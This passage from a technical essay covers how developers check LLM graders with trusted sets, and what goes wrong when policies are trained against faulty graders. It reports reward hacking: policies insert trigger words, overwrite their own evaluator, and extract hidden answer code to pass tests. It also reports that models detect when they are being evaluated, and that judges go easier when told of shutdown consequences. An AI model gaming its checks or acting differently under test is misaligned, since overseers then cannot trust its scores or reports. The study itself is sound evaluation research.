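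A developer can also test whether the grader recognises an item. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did this with judges that score research proposals, using a collection that Ho and colleagues (2026) had based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. They counted a proposal as recognised only if they could verify the judge's claim against the paper's title. Qwen 3.5 recognised 12% of the proposals, and its successor, Qwen 3.6, recognised 29%. They needed to verify the claims because Gemma 3 claimed to recognise 36% of the proposals but could not back this up.

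A grader can recognise a paper without having memorised its label. When Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of the judges, scores changed by 0.155 standard deviations more on recognised proposals. But those proposals were also older and had higher ratings from human reviewers, and either difference might explain the result. Disguising the titles cut recognition from 29% to 3%, but the effect on scores was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The experiment shows that a newer grader can have more exposure to a trusted set than an older one, but not that the exposure raised its score.

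A grader can also have an unfair advantage on a trusted set it has never seen. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), GPT-4 decided which response was correct for some of the difficult prompts in RewardBench. This favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, because they have learned to choose as GPT-4 does. The same paper reports that the top reward models exceed 95% on RewardBench, while the best reaches only 64.3% on another test, JudgeBench. JudgeBench may just be harder, so the gap isn't evidence of memorisation.

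The obvious precaution is to keep the trusted items private and write new ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used human prompts that had not appeared in earlier tests, but once published, those prompts can be used in the next round of training.

### Can language models tell when they are being tested?

Language models can often tell a test from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They followed each record with up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. A record scored higher when more of the answers pointed to an evaluation.

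The result is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real exchange, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Each of the three large companies had its best result with its newest model. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) reported up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

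The way the questions were chosen could have inflated the new figures. For each model, Li and colleagues tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20 and kept the one that worked best on a fifth of the records. They checked for inflation with four of the models on a smaller set of records. The chosen questions still gave an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.91 on the records kept out of the search.

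These figures measure what a model can do when asked. They don't measure how often it considers unprompted whether it is being tested, which seems to vary widely. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated other models' answers to factual questions from 0 to 100 by how strongly they showed awareness of a test. About 97% of the answers from a Qwen model scored zero, while most of those from later versions of Olmo 3 scored close to 100.

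Training can increase such remarks without anyone intending it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on a stage of o3's training that aimed only to make it more capable, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) revisited in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. In tests of whether the model would behave badly, the share of responses whose reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no tests of that kind. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. Marking a solution is more like a test of ability, so the rise may have little bearing on graders. These figures count only what the model wrote in its reasoning, and a model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

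It is less clear whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened this awareness. In some, this changed how often the model took covert or unsafe actions, though the size and direction of the effect differed between models. In another, researchers added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of openly available models, and the models' answers changed little or not at all.

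### Do graders behave differently on test items?

These experiments all tested models that answer questions or carry out tasks. No study appears to have shown a grader judging an item differently because it thought the item was a test. The closest evidence comes from graders that were told what their verdicts would lead to. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges label responses as safe or unsafe. They kept the responses the same but sometimes told the judge in its instructions that low-scoring models would be retrained or shut down, or that high-scoring models would reach millions of users.

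The judges generally became more lenient. The largest change Gupta and colleagues highlight was in DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts on subtly harmful responses. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release. None of its recorded reasoning contained the words and phrases the researchers had chosen as signs that it was considering the consequences.

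The average effect is much smaller and depends on the material. Averaged over the paper's detailed results, the share of responses labelled unsafe fell by 2.7 points on one safety benchmark, HarmBench, and by 0.5 points on another, WildGuard. Some of the change was an improvement, because the judges raised fewer false alarms about safe responses. The added sentence also described consequences for the model being graded, and a grader gets no such information from a hidden trusted item.

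The experiment still supports using exactly the same prompt for trusted items as for ordinary ones. If a developer measures a grader's error rates with neutral instructions and then uses it with instructions that mention retraining or release, those rates may no longer hold.

A grader could also recognize trusted items by their style. Li and colleagues had six models judge how test-like records of real coding work by the same six models looked. All six judges rated the records from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, though none of the records came from a test. Which model produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores, mainly because of the model's style rather than the tasks its users brought. Answers written by experts may likewise look different from the policy's answers. A developer could check for this by asking several models to sort a mixture of trusted and ordinary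 items. If they do no better than chance, style probably doesn't reveal much. Taking the trusted items from the policy's own output avoids most of the problem.

A difference in style between trusted items and other items can do harm even if the grader can't distinguish tests from ordinary work. Training a grader on trusted labels rewards it for using anything that predicts those labels. If one model inserted all the planted errors and its edits share a turn of phrase, the grader can learn to reject that phrase. It can then score well on planted errors while missing the mistakes that the policy makes.

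### Labelling ordinary items afterwards

Experts can label a random sample of ordinary items after the grader has judged them, and the developer can then compare the grader's accuracy on this sample with its accuracy on the fixed trusted set. This check, described in the previous section, works against selection, memorisation and recognition.

The check takes fewer expert labels for a machine grader than for a crowd. An expert's label tests only the few crowd workers who answered that question, but a single machine grader has judged every item, so every label tests it.

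Suppose the grader is right on 90% of 200 fixed items and on 80% of 200 sampled ones. The gap is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With only 50 sampled items, the interval would run from about −2 to 22, and the developer couldn't rule out chance.

A gap can also come from a different mix of answers. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% is right 82% of the time if 60% of the answers are correct, but only 76% of the time if 30% are. The developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. If these are also lower on the ordinary items, those items may be harder, or the fixed set may have overstated the grader's accuracy. Trusted items that the developer never used for tuning help to separate the causes. If the grader is also right on only 80% of those, selection is the likely cause. If it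 is right on 90% of them, the developer should look for memorised items, signs that an item is a test, or harder ordinary answers.

The sample of answers sent to experts has to be random. Choi and colleagues warn that selecting answers on which a model reported low confidence can under-represent mistakes made with high confidence. The experts also shouldn't see the grader's verdicts or know which system produced an answer.

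Arawjo gives a worked example in which a student uses an LLM judge to compare a new version of a system with the old one. The judge's scores show no measurable difference. The student then labels 15 random outputs from each version, without knowing which is which, and uses the labels to correct the judge's scores. The corrected result favours the new version, because the judge's length bias had affected the two versions differently. The student didn't need to know about the bias beforehand, since random labels capture the effect of any error common enough to appear in the sample.

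### Retesting after an update

A developer's measurements apply to one model with one prompt. Fiedler notes that practical guides already recommend rerunning a judge on the same labelled items when the judge changes. Zhang and Yang's results show why. They compared successive versions of three openly available models on a fixed set of 48 proposals and on a larger pool of ordinary ones. They also measured how many of the top 30% of proposals changed, and how much of that change went beyond what rerunning the same version would cause:

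| Update | Shift on fixed set | Shift on ordinary proposals | Change in top 30% | Part beyond rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 59% | 14 points |

The shifts are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the new version is stricter. Mistral-Small 3.2 had the worst failure, which the average shift doesn't show. It gave 93% of the ordinary proposals the same score, so it could hardly distinguish good ones from bad. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a developer who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong.

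Zhang and Yang propose testing a judge with about 200 verdicts on the fixed set. If more than half of the scores are identical, or if the judge barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, the developer shouldn't use the judge. If the order of the proposals has changed more than it does between reruns, the developer should score everything again. If the scores have only moved up or down together, the developer can just adjust them. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the proposal needs more testing.

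The fixed set was only a rough guide to the ordinary proposals. It overstated Gemma's shift and understated the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The two GPT versions put 12.5% of the fixed items on opposite sides of the cut-off, but 33% of the ordinary ones. A developer who updates a grader should therefore label a new random sample of ordinary items too.

A grader also needs a retest when its prompt changes. When Zhang and Yang reworded their instructions without changing the meaning, the spread of Mistral-Small 3.2's scores grew from 0.31 to 0.53, while the older version's scores hardly changed. The problem also depends on the subject, since the same model didn't have it when judging code reviews.

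A fixed set becomes less useful with each retest. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on it is again selecting for performance on those particular items, and a newer model may have seen them in training, as Qwen 3.6 apparently had. Replacing part of the set at each update limits both problems. The developer also needs to run the old and new graders on the same new items, because otherwise a harder batch could make the new grader look worse.

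## Does a grader's score survive training against it?

In the search job described earlier, some workers may have accepted iPhone cases as matches for "iphone", but this mistake did not add more iPhone cases to the job. A policy trained on a grader's verdicts, however, produces more of whatever the grader passes, including what it passes by mistake. The error rates a developer measures before training therefore describe the outputs of a policy that training replaces.

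### One output in a thousand

Suppose one in every 1,000 of the policy's outputs is wrong but always passes, and the grader makes no other mistakes. As calculated earlier, a trusted set of 300 outputs has a 74% chance of containing no such output, in which case the grader scores 100%.

Suppose the policy attempts a problem it can't solve, so every pass is false. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false pass in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%.

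Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each answer's mark with the average of its group. If the grader rejects all eight answers in a group, every mark equals the average and the group has no effect on the policy. If only one passes, it scores +2.65 and the others score −0.38 each. A correct answer scores less than +2.65 in any group of eight where two or more pass.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this process to natural selection, because outputs with above-average marks become more common and the rest become rarer. If f is the share of outputs that fool the grader, and nothing else passes, their equation becomes

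growth of f per step = learning rate × [f × (1 − f)]<sup>1.5</sup>

If f starts at 0.1% and reaches 50% at step 1,000, this equation gives only 1% at about step 690 and 10% at about step 915. The equation assumes large groups. With groups of eight, the slow start lasts longer because most groups contain no pass. But a real policy may move faster, since a phrase rewarded on one problem can become more likely on others.

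The original 300 outputs don't change during training, so the grader still scores 100% on them even when half of the policy's answers to the problem are false passes.

On problems the policy can solve, a wrong answer that the grader passes earns the same mark as a correct one, so it has no advantage. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy could overwrite its own evaluator, and it succeeded most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

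### Random errors

Many experiments on noisy graders use random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct. Rad and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and flipped some of the marks at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. The results below are averages of five runs, and J is sensitivity + specificity − 1:

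| Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Their theory predicts that random errors merely slow training when J is above zero, and that training makes the policy worse when J is below zero. The experiment supports the second prediction but was too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

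With J at 0.3, false passes did more harm than false rejections. When a policy is right 13% of the time, the lenient grader (70% false passes) passes about 74% of its answers, most of them wrong. The strict grader (70% false rejections) passes only 4%, all of them correct. In groups of eight, correct answers outscore wrong ones by about 0.75 points on average with the strict grader and 0.60 with the lenient one. Rad and colleagues link the result to their formulas for the late stages of training, but those formulas favour the lenient grader.

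The way errors are grouped also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 374 Python problems and sometimes flipped every mark in a group at once. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the model scored within one percentage point of one trained with correct marks. Its score was about two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. At 20%, the true difference could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

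Flipping the marks on individual answers did more damage than flipping whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 86.4% with individual flips, 89.1% with whole-group flips and 90.0% with correct marks. One likely reason is that flipping a whole group of identical marks leaves them identical, so the flip has no effect on training. Flipping one mark in a group of rejected answers creates a single false pass, which gets a very high score.

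Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors partly cancelled out. A real grader with a blind spot would give the same wrong verdict every time. When they used language models as graders instead, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70.4% with a four-billion-parameter one, in one run each.

A wrong answer key is a different kind of error because it applies to only one problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training reinforces a wrong label only if the policy can produce the matching answer. If the key is 17 and the policy never answers 17, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

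The harder test uses the policy's own mistakes as the answer key. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the policy's most common wrong ones. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most results stayed close to those with correct labels. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science but deteriorated at 50% on graph problems, as did Llama models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with less favourable results, in which labels of this kind lowered mathematics scores by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

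Results from Qwen models on mathematics need particular caution. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on one benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. When a model improves this much without useful marks, a bad grader can look harmless. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The experiment by Rad and colleagues also used a Qwen model, but on Python problems, where uninformative marks raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

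### Errors a policy can learn to cause

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that depend on what the policy writes. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer, and built one error at a time into the grader:

| Grader's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or false rejections | Mostly a delay |
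| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Passes wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Passes anything containing "python" | Collapses |

False rejections did little lasting harm because the policies learned to avoid them. When the grader rejected English, one policy switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject.

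False passes were worse. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The policy that learned to write "Certainly" mostly still showed its working, with the word added in front. The policy that learned to write "python" wrote code it couldn't run and then made up a result.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with *conditional advantage*, the average score a perfect grader would give to all outputs that contain a given pattern. Rewarding a common pattern makes the policy worse if this average is negative. If it is positive, the policy keeps some of its ability but stops improving once almost all of its outputs pass.

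A grader's initial error rate didn't predict the results of training with it. One grader passed wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. A second passed them on one side only, so it made fewer errors at the start, but training with it gave worse results. A developer who chose between the two by their scores on a trusted set would have picked the second.

These experiments also suggest a limit to the one-in-1,000 example, because uncommon patterns with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training. However, the researchers chose patterns that appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs, so even the rarest was about 50 times as common as the output in the example. The policies could also solve some of the sums from the start, so correct answers competed with the false passes.

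Graders with natural errors can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten training runs against an LLM judge collapsed, mostly within about 170 steps. In another study, among the criteria that a weak medical judge newly credited, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Other researchers have found inputs that make many graders pass wrong answers, so a policy can find something to exploit even if its grader isn't particularly bad.

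The same problem can make a capability test nearly uninterpretable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

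| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating left no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The report doesn't establish that training against faulty graders caused the higher rate, but it does show that people have to inspect outputs graded as successful, because counting the cheating as success would have raised the estimate at least 24-fold.

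### Correcting the rewards

The correction introduced earlier for pass rates has an equivalent for training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* replaces each mark with

corrected reward = (mark − false-positive rate) / J

The grader in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so the corrected score is (1 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 1.17, for a pass and −0.5 for a rejection. Correct answers then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and wrong ones average zero, as they would with a perfect grader.

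Group Relative Policy Optimization would cancel this correction, because scoring each answer relative to its group gives the same scores for 1.17 and −0.5 as for 1 and 0. The method therefore applies the corrected values after that scoring step.

A second version needs only the false-rejection rate. If that rate is 10%, every pass gets a weight of +0.1 and every rejection −0.9. Correct answers then average zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9). If the grader passes 30% of wrong answers, those average −0.6 (0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9). Training therefore pushes the policy away from wrong answers and, on average, neither rewards nor penalizes correct ones.

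The developer can estimate the false-rejection rate during training by having another grader recheck a random sample of rejections. Suppose a rule-based checker passes 720 answers and rejects 1,000. If the other grader rechecks 100 of the rejections and overturns eight, about 80 of the 1,000 rejected answers were correct. The estimated rate is 80 / (720 + 80), or 10%. The calculation assumes every passed answer is correct, which is reasonable only if the checker almost never passes a wrong one.

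Gupta and Joshi report that this version raised the result from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where false rejections depended on the answer's format. With real graders, the gains over ordinary training were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another study, mathematics results rose by up to 6.7 points after researchers estimated the error rates from labelled examples.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that corrections brought no significant improvement when errors depended on the question. Gupta and Joshi report that the second version failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

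Gupta and Joshi also note that nobody has tested these corrections against false passes that a policy can learn to cause. There is little reason to expect them to work, because they use only the mark. They give a false pass the same value as a true one, so the policy still gains by producing false passes.

### Labelling the policy's current outputs

A trusted set used in training has to be updated as the policy changes. Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ sharply between two models, and they may differ in the same way between early and late versions of a policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader, used without reference answers, whose specificity fell from 68% to 17% as the models it judged became stronger. They recommend measuring a grader at the start and end of training.

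Fresh samples work because an exploited error becomes easier to find as it spreads. In the one-in-1,000 example, a new random sample of 300 outputs initially has a 26% chance of containing a false pass. Once false passes make up 1% of outputs, the chance is 95%. According to the growth equation, nearly a third of the time then remains before the false pass makes up half of all answers to the problem. A developer who labels a new sample only at the end of the run will find the error too late.

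To find errors sooner, the developer can send experts more of the outputs that training rewards most. A pass-or-fail grader gives every pass the same mark, but training rewards a pass most when it is the only one among the attempts at that problem. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems, of which it can't solve 1,000 and gets the other 9,000 right half the time. Suppose also that the grader wrongly passes about eight of the 8,000 attempts at the unsolvable problems. The solvable problems will produce about 280 lone passes, nearly all of them correct. Experts who label every lone pass will find about eight false ones with fewer than 300 labels, while a random sample of 300 outputs would probably contain none. With real problems, experts would have more correct answers to sort through, because difficult problems also produce many lone passes.

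A sample chosen this way no longer represents the policy's outputs, so the developer has to reweight it to estimate overall error rates. Each labelled output counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the grader passes 6,000 of 10,000 current answers, and experts label 150 random passes and 50 random rejections:

| | Labelled | Each stands for | Found correct | Found incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
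| Passed | 150 | 40 answers | 135 | 15 |
| Rejected | 50 | 80 answers | 5 | 45 |

Of all 10,000 answers, then, an estimated 135 × 40 + 5 × 80 = 5,800 are correct and 15 × 40 + 45 × 80 = 4,200 are incorrect. The grader passed an estimated 5,400 of the correct answers and rejected 3,600 of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is about 93% and its specificity about 86%. Without reweighting, the same labels would give 96% and 75%, and the policy's accuracy would appear to be 70% instead of 58%.

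Every output needs some chance of being selected, because weighting cannot correct for a group the experts never see. The developer should combine the extra labels with a random sample of all outputs, like the later sample of ordinary items described in the previous section.

There is some evidence that carefully choosing which problems to label helps training itself. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy learned mainly from its own majority answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

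Egashira and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty grader with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect grader every tenth step was mostly enough to stop accuracy from levelling off too low, but preventing collapse required using it every other step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty grader, along with correct reasoning. A developer who measured only the policy's accuracy would have missed that the faulty grader was passing nearly every wrong answer.

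Training against a grader can also make trusted labels less reliable. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained policies against LLM judges that reasoned before grading. Their outputs also fooled the stronger judge used as the trusted standard. Experts may likewise find outputs from late in training harder to grade, which is a reason to have more than one expert label the highest-scoring ones.

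### A trusted test with faulty checks

SWE-bench Verified is a fixed set of 500 software problems. A model submits a change to a program, and hidden tests check whether the change solves the problem. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each audited problem.

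At least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of all 500, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

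Such flaws matter more as models improve. These 82 problems would make up about a fifth of the failures of a model that fails 400 of the 500, but they make up three-fifths for one that fails only the 138. The same set can therefore be good enough to compare weak models but misleading for strong ones.

The flaws can also reward memory over skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the software's release notes. Using tests like these as training rewards would reinforce this kind of recall.

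Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, its audit mainly found correct solutions that the tests rejected. To find wrong solutions that passed, it would have had to examine problems that models had solved.

### When a fixed set may be enough

Some graders leave a policy little to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics have a precision of at least 99%, so at most one in 100 of the answers they pass is wrong. On one benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but passed no wrong ones. The main risk with such a checker is that rejecting correct answers slows learning, and a fixed set may be enough to measure how often it does so.

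A grader that passes some wrong answers may still be harmless if the policy can't reliably produce those answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy was trained on Python problems and graded with incomplete tests. The false passes raised its training reward by 8.37 points but changed its accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and they did not become more common over 800 steps. Incomplete tests pass particular mistakes on particular problems, which are harder to exploit than a word that makes the grader pass any answer.

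A check can be exact and still test the wrong thing. On a logic benchmark, the checker tested only whether a model's answer labelled the examples correctly. Policies learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and their rewards and true performance diverged from about step 250. A developer needs to know that a check covers the whole task before relying on its precision.

Shorter runs give a policy less time to find a grader's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into LLM judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 steps and never exploited the other two. But when Egashira's grader passed answers that were only close to correct, it was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found, in runs of only 80 steps, that a grader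 that measures the wrong thing redirects the policy instead of slowing it down.

Frequent audits can make up for a longer run if the developer stops or changes the grader as soon as they find a problem. A fixed set can still catch changes in the grader, such as a faulty update, but the audits have to use the policy's current outputs. These exploits appeared after 50 to 500 steps, so auditing an LLM judge every few dozen steps would be cautious. A well-tested mathematics checker could probably go much longer between audits.
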